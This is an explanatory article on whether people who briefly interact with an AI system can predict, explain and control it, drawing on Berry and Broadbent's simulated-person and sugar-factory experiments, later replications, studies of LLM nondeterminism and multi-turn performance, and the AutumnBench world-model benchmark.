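# Can people predict, explain and control an AI system they have only interacted with briefly?

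## What it means to understand a partner you cannot see inside

Most people who use an artificial intelligence (AI) system know it only from sending it messages and reading its replies. They cannot inspect the computation that produces those replies. Even developers can only partly interpret that computation in a large language model (LLM), a program trained on large amounts of text that can hold a conversation. Psychologists have studied how much people learn about a system by interacting with it since at least 1984, when volunteers in one experiment talked with a simulated "computer person". Researchers in human-computer interaction and AI safety have since studied the question too. It matters in practice because companies and a growing number of laws rely on people to supervise AI systems and step in when something goes wrong.

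Suppose Ana chats for ten minutes with a bot she has never used before. Some of its replies are warm and some are curt, and nobody tells her why. An experimenter then gives her three tasks. First, she predicts whether the bot's reply to a message she has never sent will be warm or curt. Second, she identifies which of her messages caused a curt reply in her transcript. Third, she tries to get a warm reply from the bot within five messages. Ten minutes is a realistic length, since participants in *Neural Transparency* (2025) configured a chatbot companion for emotional support and had ten minutes to talk with it before answering a questionnaire. No published experiment seems to have given the same people all three tasks with a language model, so the evidence has to come from studies that set one or two of them.

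### The tests and how to score them

The machine-run agent that Ana talks to is her *partner*. Its *hidden rule* is whatever determines its next response, given its current state and the message it receives. This rule may be one line of arithmetic in a toy program, but in an LLM it consists of billions of numerical parameters plus any instructions the operator has added. The ten minutes of chat are the *exploration phase*, during which Ana builds a *mental model*, a working picture of how the partner behaves. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) follow the design researcher Donald Norman in including the effect of a person's own behaviour on the system in this model, which each new interaction adjusts.

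Her three tasks then have names:

- In a *prediction test*, the person says what the partner will do next, and the experimenter counts how often the partner does it.
- In an *explanation test*, the person says what caused a response, and the experimenter compares the answer with the true cause. An experimenter who wrote the hidden rule can read the cause off it. Otherwise he has to measure it, for instance by running the conversation again without the message in question (counterfactual replay).
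- In a *control test*, the person tries to bring the partner to a set state, and the experimenter counts successes within a fixed number of messages.

Each score means little without the *chance level*, the score that guessing or random action would reach. Chromik and colleagues asked people eight questions about the output of a model that rates loan risk. Six questions had five possible answers and two had three, so a guesser would get 6 × 1/5 + 2 × 1/3 right on average, a little under two. In a control test, the chance level depends on the partner. If nine in ten of the bot's replies are warm whatever anyone writes, Ana will almost certainly get her warm reply within five messages, so her success doesn't show that she can control the bot.

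*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017) describes two similar tests for machine learning models. In *forward simulation*, a person sees an input and an explanation and must predict the model's output. In *counterfactual simulation*, the person also sees the output and must say what to change to get a different one. This second test is partly about explanation and partly about control, since picking the right change takes some idea of what produced the output.

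Psychologists who study theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others believe and want, make a similar distinction. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) separates an associative form, which maps cues to likely behaviour, from a causal form, which treats mental states as causes of behaviour. It uses the term "planning theory of mind" for using causal understanding to choose interventions during a live interaction. The classic experiments mostly test only prediction. In one, a child hears that Sally put her marble in a basket and that it was moved while she was away, then says where Sally will look for it, but is not asked to get her to look somewhere else.

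### Passing one test and failing another

Suppose a bot has a hidden rule: it replies warmly to any message of more than twenty words and curtly to anything shorter. Ana happens to write long messages about her childhood and short ones about her job, so she concludes that she should stick to her childhood. She passes the control test even though she has the rule wrong, because she repeats what worked and tells another long childhood story. When asked to predict the reply to a five-word message about her childhood, she wrongly expects a warm one. When asked to explain the curt replies, she says they came from talking about her job.

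A participant's prediction score also depends on which messages the experimenter picks. Suppose she usually writes long messages about her childhood and short ones about work. If the test messages follow the same pattern, she can get full marks while mistaking an effect of length for an effect of topic, or the reverse. Only short messages about childhood or long ones about work will expose the mistake. A high prediction score is therefore good evidence of understanding only when the test messages separate features that occurred together during the exploration phase.

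The opposite case is a bot that turns curt after the tenth message regardless of what anyone has written. After two conversations, Ana can predict exactly when the change will come and explain that it depends on the number of messages, not on what she writes. But she will score zero at keeping the bot warm past the tenth message, because no message can do that.

Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, give a formal account of this limit. They treat a conversation as a control process in which the next response depends on everything so far:

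xₜ = φ(xₜ₋₁, …, x₀; uₜ₋₁, …, u₀)

Here x₀ is the opening prompt, the later x's are the model's responses, the u's are the user's inputs and φ is the model. A measurement, such as length or formality, turns each response into a value. The *reachable set* contains every value that some sequence of inputs can produce from a given opening. A system is *controllable* on a set of values if the user can reach every value in the set from any opening within some number of turns. Cheng and colleagues report that current text and image models seldom meet this condition, even on simple tasks. A person who fails a control test may therefore still understand the partner well.

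The same paper contains a formula that shows how little a brief chat can establish by brute force. Suppose the user samples messages in some fixed way and sorts the responses into N kinds. To be sure, with probability 1 − δ, of having seen every kind that comes up with probability p or more at a given turn, it is enough to collect

m ≥ max(N, log(δ/N) / log(1 − p))

independent samples. For a bot with five moods, 95% confidence and a cut-off of one in ten, that makes 44 separate conversations from the same opening. Ana has had one. The guarantee assumes nothing about how the model works, which is why it asks for so many, and a person with a good guess about the rule can manage with far fewer. Anyone who learns a partner in ten minutes is leaning on such guesses, often carried over from dealing with people, and the partner may not fit them.

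### Messages people choose and messages they receive

Jiang and Wang (2026), in *The Social World Model Evaluation Gap*, make a related distinction about machines that model people. In their example, an assistant negotiating on someone's behalf may recognise that the other side is frustrated, which is an estimate of a current state, or get a good deal, which is task success. Neither shows that the assistant can forecast how the other side would respond to a concession now. For Ana, the equivalents are noticing that the bot has become curt, getting it to be warm, and predicting how it will reply to a message the experimenter picks.

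It matters who picks the message because people often concede when they already expect agreement. In 100 invented negotiations, half take place in a good mood and half in a bad one. A good mood leads to agreement 80% of the time and a bad mood 20%, whether or not the negotiator concedes. Negotiators concede in 40 of the 50 good-mood cases and 10 of the 50 bad-mood ones. Someone who reads the records without knowing the moods will find that 68% of concessions were followed by agreement, compared with 32% of refusals to concede. If a coin flip had decided who conceded, both figures would be 50%.

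Statisticians write the two quantities as P(Y | h, a) and P(Y | h, do(a)), where Y is the response, h is the history of the interaction so far and a is the move. The first is how often Y followed in cases with history h where somebody happened to make move a. The second is how often Y would follow in cases with history h if the move were set to a, whatever the person had been inclined to do. Estimating the second from recorded data requires further assumptions, chiefly that h contains everything that influenced both the choice of move and the response, and that the records include the move often enough. Ana's ten minutes are recorded data of this kind. She chose every message for reasons tied to how the chat was going, so her beliefs about what the bot responds to depend on how she chose.

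Jiang and Wang then checked how often researchers test the second kind of forecast. They counted an evaluation as a test only if the system or the experimenter chose the action, a real person responded, and somebody scored a forecast of that response that took the action into account. They collected 113 works from 1999 to 2026, and 106 of them reported an evaluation they could classify.

| What the main evaluation checks | Works |
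|---|---|
| What the other agent thinks or feels at present | 25 |
| Whether the system reaches its goal | 40 |
| What followed the actions in recorded data | 32 |
| How a person responded to an action the system or procedure selected | 9 |

Only 2 of the 106 pass the full test, both from the bottom row. A 2014 study of an educational game chose the next tutoring action at random and predicted what learners would do. A 2020 study randomly assigned the robot demonstrations people saw and predicted how much they would trust the robot on other tasks. Jiang and Wang also read every experiment in the 25 language-model works and found none that qualified.

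The count covers only their sample and may be too low for the field as a whole. One author coded the whole corpus knowing the hypothesis, starting from classifications proposed by language models. A second author regraded the decisive cases blind and found the same two studies. Both studies turned up only in a late search for such cases, which suggests there could be others. The distinction does not depend on the count. In the educational-game study, predictions of held-out data improved, but the teaching policy chosen on the basis of those predictions earned less reward, so better prediction did not improve control.

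The logic of machines forecasting people also applies to people forecasting machines, and one obstacle gets smaller. An experimenter can copy a conversation with a bot, send each of two messages from the same point and compare the replies, whereas nobody can return a human negotiator to the same point to test a different offer. Jiang and Wang's proposed experiment also suggests a stricter standard than chance. They would compare a full forecast with one that ignores the move and one that ignores the conversation, using the Brier score, (p̂ − Y)², where p̂ is the forecast probability and Y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If Ana predicts "warm" for every compliment and "curt" for every complaint, she may well beat chance without learning anything about how this particular conversation affects the replies.

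### Why feeling sure is weak evidence

Asking Ana whether she understands the bot would be much easier, but people are poor judges of their own understanding. *Understanding, fast and shallow* summarises experiments by the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil in which participants rated how well they understood everyday things such as zippers and can openers, then wrote out step by step how some of them work. After trying to explain them, participants rated their understanding lower. The overestimate was larger for mechanisms than for facts, stories or procedures.

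One plausible reason is that people mistake knowing how to operate a thing for knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that ordinary English blurs the two. Someone who asks "How does this work?" while pairing a phone with a speaker wants instructions, not an explanation of short-range radio. Ana, with her long childhood stories, can operate the bot, and that may feel to her like understanding it.

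Chromik and colleagues looked for the effect with an AI model. They gave 107 online participants up to five minutes with a table of loan-risk predictions, then up to ten with the same kind of table plus shading that showed how much each fact about the applicant had raised or lowered the prediction. Average self-rated understanding rose from 4.33 to 4.75 on a seven-point scale. Participants got an average of 2.66 of the eight prediction questions right, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing, so they had learned only a little. Their ratings hardly changed after they took the test (4.61 before, 4.63 after), and dropped to 3.64 only after they saw their results. At least in this setting, with a small model that had seven inputs and no conversation, people who were doing badly did not notice it on their own.

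Seeing a language model's explanations can also raise people's confidence much more than their accuracy. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 participants' confidence in predicting GPT-4 rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale once they saw its explanations, while their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

### What a language model adds

Ana's twenty-word rule always gives the same reply to the same message, but a language model's replies usually vary. The model builds a reply piece by piece, drawing each piece from a probability distribution, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors the most likely pieces. At temperature zero the model always takes the most likely piece, yet replies from online services still vary. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, attributes this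 mainly to server load. The server processes many users' requests together, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the hardware adds up rounded numbers. This creates tiny differences that can alter the text, so the replies Ana sees depend partly on how many other people are using the service.

*Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) repeated identical prompts on two small, older models. At temperature zero, about 24% of runs of GPT-4o mini and 9% of runs of Llama 3.1 8B gave distinct outputs; at 0.7, almost every run did. These figures count differences in wording, so they probably overstate how much behaviour varied, since two differently worded replies can be equally warm. But *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) notes that at any temperature above zero, a model can also give inconsistent answers to the same question on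 different occasions, with nothing in the context to account for it.

Randomness in the bot's replies limits how accurately anyone can predict them. If the bot replies warmly to a given message 70% of the time, someone who understands it perfectly will predict "warm" and be wrong 30% of the time. Her best possible Brier score, from forecasting a 70% chance of warmth, is 0.21 on average, where zero would be perfect. An experimenter who reports only how much better than chance people did may blame them for errors that no one could have avoided.

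The other difficulty is that a language model's reply depends on the whole conversation, so the same message can have different effects at turn two and turn nine. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, cut complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. Across 15 models, average performance fell from about 90% with the whole instruction given at once to 65% with the same information spread out. Most of the loss came from a wider gap between a model's best and worst runs. The models tended to fill in missing details early and keep relying on the resulting answer, even when later messages contradicted it. These models date from spring 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better, but their replies still depend on earlier turns because of how they produce text.

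For Ana, this means that a remark she made six messages earlier may have caused a curt reply, even though it seemed to have no effect at the time. Her explanation is also hard to check. If the experimenter reruns the conversation once without that remark and gets a warm reply, this proves little, because the original conversation might also have produced a warm reply on a second run. He needs many reruns with the remark and many without it to tell whether she was right.

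## A simulated person with a hidden rule: the experiments begun by Berry and Broadbent

An experimenter who writes the partner's hidden rule, and keeps it short, can avoid most of those reruns. Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, did this with a simulated person who has only twelve attitudes, ranging from Very Rude through Indifferent and Polite to Loving. The simulated person, named Clegg in one version, displays one of these on a screen. The participant types one in reply, Clegg's attitude changes, and the two keep taking turns, typically 30 times. The participant has to bring Clegg to a set attitude, such as Very Friendly, and hold him there. This tests control, but participants can only pick attitudes from a list, whereas people in some recent experiments try to steer a bot by argument.

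Geddes (1997), in *The effects of learning goals on implicit and explicit learning*, gives the rule exactly. Number the attitudes from 1 (Very Rude) to 12 (Loving). Then

Clegg's new attitude = 2 × participant's attitude − Clegg's last attitude + Z

Here Z is −1, 0 or +1 at random, and results below 1 become 1 while those above 12 become 12. Ignoring Z, Clegg's attitude moves to the other side of the participant's, at the same distance from it. If he is Polite (6) and the participant answers Friendly (8), he moves to 2 × 8 − 6 = 10, which is Affectionate. The same message can therefore have different effects depending on Clegg's previous attitude. In a sample exchange that Geddes prints, the participant answers Polite twice, and Clegg goes from Affectionate to Very Cool (3) the first time and from Loving to Very Rude the second.

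The best reply is halfway between Clegg's present attitude and the target. To bring a Loving Clegg (12) down to Polite (6), the participant should answer Very Friendly (9), because 2 × 9 − 12 = 6. Answering Polite, as people ordinarily would if they wanted politeness in return, would make this Clegg Very Rude.

Because of the random step, a turn counts as on target if Clegg lands on the set attitude or right next to it. The chance level is 7.4 turns on target, the average Geddes got by simulating 50,000 sessions of 30 turns with random replies. If the three values of the random step are equally likely, someone who knew the rule exactly would be on target in about 25 of the 30 turns. When the gap between Clegg and the target is an odd number of steps, no reply is exactly halfway between them, so even the best reply leaves Clegg one step off before the random step is added. The random step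 then carries Clegg out of range a third of the time. Odd and even gaps come up about equally often in the long run, so this person would miss about one turn in six.

Berry and Broadbent's other task puts the same arithmetic into a sugar factory. The participant sets the number of workers, W, and the factory produces an amount of sugar, P:

P(t) = 2W(t) − P(t−1)

Workforce and output both run from 1 to 12, in hundreds of workers and thousands of tons, and on about two-thirds of turns the output shifts by one step at random. Suppose the target is 9, the factory starts at 6 and there are no random shifts. A manager who always sets the workforce at 9 gets outputs of 12, 6, 12, 6 and never hits the target. A manager who sets it at 8 once and then always at 9 gets 10, 8, 10, 8, which all count as on target. This happens because setting the workforce at 9 moves the output to the same distance on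 the other side of the target, so a gap of three stays three and a gap of one stays one. Over 30 turns, the two managers differ only in their first answer, but the first scores 0 and the second scores 30.

### Control without an explanation

Berry and Broadbent ran three experiments comparing how well people controlled such systems with how well they answered written questions about them afterwards. In many of the questions, participants had to predict the next output from the recent inputs and outputs and a new input. Practice improved participants' control but not their answers, while verbal instruction improved their answers but not their control. Instruction did improve control when participants also had to talk aloud during the task, though talking aloud without instruction improved neither score.

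Later replications show that practice can bring only a modest gain. Geddes asked twelve students to make Clegg Polite. They were on target in 3.3 of their first 15 turns, slightly below the 3.7 that random replies would give, and in 5.9 of the next 15. They clearly learned something, but someone who knew the rule would have been on target in twelve or thirteen of 15 turns.

People also had little to say about how they did it. In their review of the field, *Implicit learning*, Dienes and Berry (1997) recall that when Berry and Broadbent asked participants to write down their method, many left the page blank and protested that they couldn't put it into words. Others wrote that they had raised and lowered the workforce to change the amount of sugar. People who were better at control even tended to score worse on the questions. Berry and Broadbent calculated ten correlations between the two scores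 under different conditions, and nine were negative. The ten ranged from 0.21 to −0.80 and averaged −0.31. The average was reliably below zero, but only one of the individual correlations was.

Many psychologists took such results as evidence of *implicit learning*. Dienes and Berry use the term for learning the structure of a fairly complex environment, not necessarily on purpose, such that the resulting knowledge is hard to express. Native speakers know the grammar of their language in roughly this way. Hayes and Broadbent proposed in 1988 that people have two ways of learning a task like Clegg's. One is selective, takes effort and produces knowledge that people can report. The other passively collects information about what goes with what. On this reading, practice with Clegg leads to passive learning, while instruction leads to knowledge that people can put into words.

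Several later experiments seemed to support this. Stanley and colleagues (1989) had participants write complete instructions for somebody else after each block of ten turns, then gave those instructions to new participants. Instructions written just after the writer's control suddenly improved didn't help the new participants, but instructions written about four blocks later did. McGeorge and Burton (1989) turned participants' stated methods into computer programs and ran them. Only about a third of the participants had described a method that performed at least as well as they had. Squire and Frambach (1990) found that people with amnesia controlled the sugar factory as well as other people in a first session and fell behind only in a second. They suggested that by the second session the people without amnesia were building up knowledge they could consciously use.

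These results don't show that the knowledge is unconscious, because people can fail to write down what they consciously know. They may hold many scraps of knowledge with little confidence in each, or may not realise which scraps the experimenter wants. Shanks and St. John therefore argued in 1994 that researchers should call knowledge unconscious only if their questions meet two conditions. The questions must cover exactly the information that produced the performance, and they must be sensitive enough to detect everything the person consciously knows.

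Berry and Broadbent's questions arguably fail the first condition. A person can control Clegg by finding a reply that brings him closer to the target, without being able to say what every other reply would do. Broadbent and two colleagues had suggested in 1986 that participants might build a *look-up table*, a list of particular situations with the reply that suited each. Someone with such a table might remember to answer Indifferent when Clegg is Cool without knowing why this works.

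Marescaux, Luc and Karnas (1989) tested this idea by showing participants a situation after 60 turns with the sugar factory and asking how many workers would bring production to the target. Participants did better when the situation came from their own session and the target was the one they had practised. They did poorly when the experimenters put a situation together at random. In situations they had previously got right, they gave the same answer as before 57% of the time. Dienes and Fahey (1995) got a similar result with the simulated person, and their participants were at chance in situations they had not met.

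So people can express what they know if the question matches that knowledge. Dienes and Berry distinguish two thresholds. Knowledge is below the *objective threshold* if people do no better than chance even when asked for it directly. It is below the *subjective threshold* if they do better than chance while believing that they are guessing, or if their confidence is unrelated to their accuracy. Dienes and Berry conclude that what people know about these systems is above the objective threshold. Many participants said they had relied on intuition or guesswork, which suggests that their knowledge was below the subjective threshold, but as of 1997 nobody had tested this by collecting confidence ratings for each control decision. If those participants' reports were accurate, they underestimated what they knew, unlike the overconfident people in the loan-risk experiment.

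### What a good controller gets to see

Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995), in *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge*, tried to explain why people who control a system well tend to answer questions about it worse. They proposed that good and bad controllers see different things.

They wrote the sugar factory out as a table with twelve rows for the present output, twelve columns for the number of workers, and the next output in each of the 144 cells. To answer a question such as "production is at 6 and you employ 9, what happens next?", the player needs the contents of one cell. Each turn of the game also shows the player one cell. Someone who reaches the target early and stays there sees the same few cells repeatedly, while someone who keeps missing sees more of the table. If the questions sample the whole table, the player who keeps missing is more likely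 to have seen the answer.

Thirty-eight students at the University of Bonn played two blocks of 30 turns, with a target of 9 and a start at 6. They then answered twelve questions, each with twelve possible answers, and an answer within one step of the correct one counted as right. They got 5 right on average, while guessing would get at most 3 right on average. In each block they saw about 20 different cells out of 144, so most of the questions concerned cells they had never visited. They got 56% of the questions about visited cells right. On the others they got 39%, which is still better than chance, perhaps because they compared the question with a similar situation they remembered.

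In a second experiment, 81 students played three blocks of 20 turns. About half had the same target throughout, and the rest had a new target in each block. The table gives the correlations from both experiments.

| Correlation between | First experiment, block 1 | First experiment, block 2 | Second experiment, one target | Second experiment, changing targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different cells seen and turns on target | −0.03 | −0.40 | −0.47 | −0.20 |
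| Different cells seen and questions right | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.33 | −0.22 |
| Turns on target and questions right | 0.01 | −0.10 | −0.21 | 0.00 |

The first two rows fit the proposal for players who had a single target and some practice. Among these players, better controllers saw fewer cells, and those who saw more cells answered more questions. But the correlation in the last row, which the proposal was meant to explain, was not reliably different from zero in any column.

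Buchner and colleagues had reason to expect this, because people who learn nothing do badly on both measures and people who work out the rule do well on both, so either group would hide a negative correlation among everyone else. A statistical procedure for finding subgroups divided the first sample into 28 students in the middle and 10 at the two extremes. The correlation between control and answers was −0.73 among the 28 and 0.61 among the 10. These correlations are weak evidence, because the procedure sorted the students by the same two scores. It did not use the number of cells seen, which among the 28 correlated −0.67 with control and 0.64 with answers, so these correlations are stronger evidence.

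The second experiment also included a stricter test, in which changing the target was supposed to make people see more of the table and therefore answer more questions. Players whose target changed did see more, 39.5 different cells against 31.1 for players with one target, but they answered fewer questions correctly, 8.2 of 24 against 9.7. Buchner and colleagues suggest that these players saw too many of the cells too rarely to remember them. They had picked up one general fact, that the largest or smallest workforce gives the largest or smallest output, and questions answerable from this fact made up 40% of their correct answers, compared with 29% for the other group. Wide experience of a partner therefore does not guarantee that a person can predict it, at least when the person has been pursuing a series of targets.

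The two experiments show that a negative correlation between control and answers needn't mean that two kinds of learning are competing. They don't settle how many learning processes there are, as Buchner and colleagues acknowledge, and they don't bear on the separate finding that practice and instruction have opposite effects.

Buchner and colleagues also cast doubt on the control scores. Five of the 38 students wrote that to get 9,000 tons one should keep about 900 workers, which is the always-answer-9 strategy. The researchers simulated 5,000 players who did this on every turn, with random shifts included. These players averaged 10.3 turns on target out of 30, with individual scores from 0 to 29. The students averaged 7.6 in their first block and about 9.1 in their second, and most of them would have been beaten by this strategy, which ignores everything the factory does. A score somewhat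 above chance on a control test can therefore come from a habit that happens to suit the target, without any learning about the partner.

### Looking for the pattern or aiming at a target

Nearly everyone in these experiments had been told to reach a target. Geddes suspected that this instruction was stopping people from finding the rule. He gave 72 Durham students 30 turns with Clegg and varied one sentence of the instructions between three equal groups. One group had to bring Clegg to a particular attitude and keep him there, another had to work out the pattern behind his behaviour, and the third had to do both. All the students then had 30 more turns to bring Clegg to a target, which was a new one for those who had been given a target before.

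Afterwards the students answered 15 prediction questions. Five repeated situations in which they had hit the target, five repeated situations in which they had missed it, and five presented situations they had never met. Someone who has only memorised what happened should do well on the old situations and badly on the new ones, while someone who knows the rule should do equally well on both. Finally, the students described in writing how they had controlled Clegg and what pattern he followed, and two judges graded the descriptions.

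| What students were told to do | Rule described correctly | Partly | Wrongly or not at all | Correlation between control and predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the pattern | 15 | 4 | 5 | 0.87 |
| Reach the target | 1 | 3 | 20 | 0.26 |
| Both | 0 | 2 | 22 | 0.38 |

The students who had looked for the pattern predicted about equally well in old and new situations, and better than the others in all of them. Those who had aimed at a target did better in old situations than in new ones, whether or not they had been on target. Those who had tried to do both did better only in old situations where they had been on target. The pattern-seekers were also the best at controlling Clegg in the second 30 turns, although they'd had no practice at it.

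This experiment comes close to giving the same people all three tests. Its explanation test asked for the general rule, whereas Ana's asked which message had caused a particular reaction, but anyone who knows Clegg's rule can work out what effect a given reply had. The three abilities went together for the pattern-seekers but not for the other two groups, whose results resembled Berry and Broadbent's. Whether control, prediction and explanation went together thus depended on what people had been trying to do while they explored.

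The first experiment had two weaknesses. The overall test of whether the three groups differed across the three kinds of question just missed significance (p = 0.096), so the finer contrasts rest on separate comparisons within each group. The pattern-seekers could also have picked up the rule during the 30 target turns that came before the questions. Geddes therefore ran a second experiment with 24 new students and asked the questions straight after the first 30 turns. Seven of the twelve pattern-seekers described the rule correctly, but none of the twelve students who had aimed at a target did. The pattern-seekers also predicted better than the 24% expected from guessing in both old and new situations, while the others did so only in old ones. This time the difference between old and new questions varied reliably with the goal. But the pattern-seekers were no longer better at controlling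 Clegg, so the evidence for their advantage at prediction and explanation is stronger than the evidence for their advantage at control.

An obvious explanation for these results, based on Buchner and colleagues' proposal, is that people without a target may see more of what Clegg can do. They saw slightly more, with 23.1 different combinations of Clegg's attitude and their own reply in 30 turns, compared with 20.6 for people with a target. To test whether this mattered, Geddes had 48 more students watch a recorded session, one exchange at a time. Half of them watched someone who had been aiming at a target, and half watched someone who had been looking for the pattern. Within each half, some had to find the pattern, and the rest had to get a feel for how Clegg responds because they would have to control him later.

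Which records people watched made no reliable difference, but their instructions did. Of the 24 observers who looked for the pattern, 12 described it correctly and 5 partly. They beat chance on every measure, including control of a partner they had only watched. Of the 24 who were preparing to control the partner, one described the rule correctly and three partly, and as groups they did no better than chance on any measure. The sample was small, with twelve students per condition, and the records differed in variety by only two or three combinations, too few to show that variety never matters. The comparison between instructions is still strong, because people with equivalent evidence learned the rule or failed to depending on what they were looking for.

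Geddes explains this with a model by Klahr and Dunbar (1988) in which people search two spaces, one of possible rules and one of particular moves and their results. People looking for a pattern go back and forth between the two, thinking up a rule and then trying a move that would test it. People given a target stay in the space of moves, because on each turn they have to decide what to do next. They may still form rules of thumb, such as keeping their own replies in the polite region, but these are about reaching the target and seldom lead to the rule behind Clegg's behaviour.

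The model also helps explain why Berry and Broadbent found in 1988 that people did worse with a hard-to-spot rule when told to look for it. Those people were already trying to reach a target, so they had two goals, like one group of Geddes's students. That group did worse at control than students with only a target, both in the first 30 turns and in the next 30. In a further experiment, Geddes had students call out random numbers while they learned. The pattern-seekers then lost their advantage, and every group did well only in situations where they had been on target before. Finding even this short rule apparently takes more attention than people have left while pursuing a target or doing a second task.

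Most people who talk with a chatbot want something from it, so they are more like the students with a target. Ana might understand her bot better if she spent her ten minutes trying to find out what makes it curt. Some recent tests let people explore with no set goal before the questions begin. But Geddes's pattern-seekers knew there was a pattern to find, and it was a one-line rule that depended only on the last exchange. His results don't show that looking for a rule would work as well with a partner whose reply depends on everything said so far.

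### Taking the knowledge elsewhere

Another way to find out what someone has learned is to change the setting and keep the rule. Berry and Broadbent (1988) used four tasks with the same underlying equation, two involving a simulated person and two involving transport, by bus or by train. Practice on one task helped participants with the other task of the same kind, but not with tasks of the other kind. Telling participants how the two similar tasks were related reduced this benefit. Dienes and Berry (1997) counted such limited transfer among the typical features of implicit learning.

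Delaying a message's effect by one turn was enough to make the cause hard to find. In an easier version of the simulated person, the response is the participant's latest reply plus a constant and a little noise. A harder version uses the reply before that one instead. People who practised the easy version could answer questions about new situations, and watching someone else play it helped people control it later. With the harder rules, their knowledge was limited to situations they had been in, and watching did not help.

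Geddes then asked whether the learner's goal affects what carries over to a new task. In his last two experiments, students moved from Clegg to the sugar factory, which follows the same pattern. Students who had aimed at a target with Clegg could cope with small changes, such as a new target attitude, but what they had learned did not help them in the factory. Those who had looked for the pattern carried over only part of their knowledge at first. After closer analysis, Geddes concluded that the factory was the more complex task, so he built a simpler version and ran the experiment again. This time the students who had looked for the pattern could apply what they had learned from Clegg to the factory, but those who had aimed at a target still could not.

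## Free exploration followed by unannounced tests: AutumnBench

Geddes's students learned Clegg's rule best when they had no target to reach, but they had been told there was a pattern to find. In *Benchmarking World-Model Learning*, Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gave 517 people small interactive worlds to explore with no stated goal, and set them a task only afterwards. The worlds are grids of coloured cells that react to clicks and arrow keys. No study seems to have used this design with a partner that talks, so AutumnBench's results apply to Ana's case only indirectly, but the design is the nearest thing to a template for testing her.

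### How the design works

Warrier and colleagues call the design WorldTest and their set of 43 worlds AutumnBench. Each run has four steps:

1. The experimenter tells the person what type of task will follow, such as reaching a goal, without giving any details.
2. The person explores the world for as long as they like. They can click on cells, press keys, do nothing, or reset the world to its starting state.
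3. When the person asks for the test, the experimenter fills in the details of the task and builds a new version of the world around it.
4. The person acts in the new version, and the experimenter scores what they do.

In symbols, the third step applies a function τ to the original world M and a set of details ξ:

τ(M, ξ) = (M′, R, H)

M′ is the new version of the world, R is the scoring rule and H is the number of steps in the test. Changing τ changes the type of task within the same world, and changing ξ gives another question of the same type.

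People have no target while they explore, so they can't pass the test by repeating whatever worked, as Ana could with her long childhood stories. They also never have to describe the rule, because WorldTest scores only actions. This means it can capture knowledge that people can't put into words, which Berry and Broadbent's participants may have had.

The tests are only partly unannounced, because every participant took a tutorial on one type of task before exploring. Someone who expects a task about reaching a goal may explore differently from someone who expects a task about making predictions, and Geddes's results suggest that this can affect how much they learn.

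### One world and three tasks

Warrier and colleagues illustrate their worlds with a treasure hunt on a five-by-five grid. The player uses the arrow keys to move a grey cell, the probe. There are three treasures, which are gold when visible, but at least one starts out hidden and looks like any other black cell. A blue bar along the top shows the probe's distance from the nearest treasure, with a random error of up to one unit, like the random step in Clegg's rule. Clicking on a hidden treasure turns it gold. Nobody tells the player any of this. The player may notice that the bar shrinks near gold cells, then that it also shrinks near a certain black cell, and click that cell to see why.

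In the *masked-frame* task, the player watches a recording of a fixed series of moves. Part of the grid is covered towards the end, and the player picks which of six options shows what is under the cover in the last frame. In the treasure world, the recording might show the bar shrinking as the probe approaches a black cell, then a click on that cell after it has been covered. A player who understands the bar will pick the option with a gold cell there. The task tests prediction, and the player cannot rely on habits because the experimenter chose the moves. It matches prediction only loosely, because the player may learn something new about the world from the rest of the recording during the test.

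The *planning* task tests control. The player sees a picture of part of the grid and has to make the live grid match it, for instance by producing a gold cell in the bottom row. Its weakness is that random play often succeeds. Warrier and colleagues ran a program that clicked, pressed keys or did nothing at random. Averaged over the 43 worlds, it reached the goal within 1,000 steps 39.9% of the time, always succeeding in nine worlds and never in 13. The display that people used ran at three to eight steps a second, so 1,000 steps would take them two to six minutes. The summary of the 2026 conference version, *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, describes the test problems as solvable only with a correct model of the world, which can't be right for the nine planning problems that random play always solved.

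In the *change-detection* task, the world behaves as before until one of its rules changes. The left arrow might start moving the probe right, for example. The player presses a button on noticing this, then picks the first frame in which the change shows. Warrier and colleagues define the correct frame, t*, as the first one that the old rules could not have produced. A bar that reads one unit too high would not count, since the old rules allow for such errors. A player who names frame t scores

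- 0 if t is more than one frame before t*
- 1 if t is t* or the frame before it
- 1.377 / (1 − (t/t*) · e^(−t/t*)) − 1.178 if t is later than t*

An answer twice as late as it should be still scores 0.71, and every late answer scores at least about 0.2, but most early answers score 0. A player with no idea when the change happened should therefore name a late frame.

Change detection is the closest of these tasks to an explanation test, but the match is poor because the player only has to say when the world began to behave differently. The player does have to compare what happened with what the old rules would have produced, and Ana has to make a similar comparison to say how her bot would have replied if she had left a message out. But Ana could notice at once that the bot had turned curt without knowing which message was responsible.

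### What people and models scored

Warrier and colleagues recruited participants online and excluded people who were colour blind or who failed attention or comprehension checks. Twenty people attempted each of the 129 problems, and each person attempted about five on average. Participants took only one type of test each, so the study can't show whether people who are good at predicting a world are also good at controlling it.

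The human score of 90.2% is based on the 80th percentile of 20 participants' scores on each problem, not the average. Warrier and colleagues chose this measure because low scores from online participants often reflect a lack of effort. On a problem scored 1 or 0, it gives full marks if at least five of the 20 people succeed. If all 20 guessed on a masked-frame problem, they would have nearly a one in four chance of earning full marks. In a planning world that random play solves half the time, 20 people playing at random would almost certainly earn them.

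Even so, guessing can't explain an overall score of 90.2%. The three types of task count equally, so even perfect scores on two of them would require at least 70% on the third. On most prediction problems, then, at least a quarter of the people who tried had learned enough from exploring to pick the right answer. People also scored about the same in worlds with and without random events. The scores show what people can learn this way when they make an effort, but they are weak evidence of how a typical person would do.

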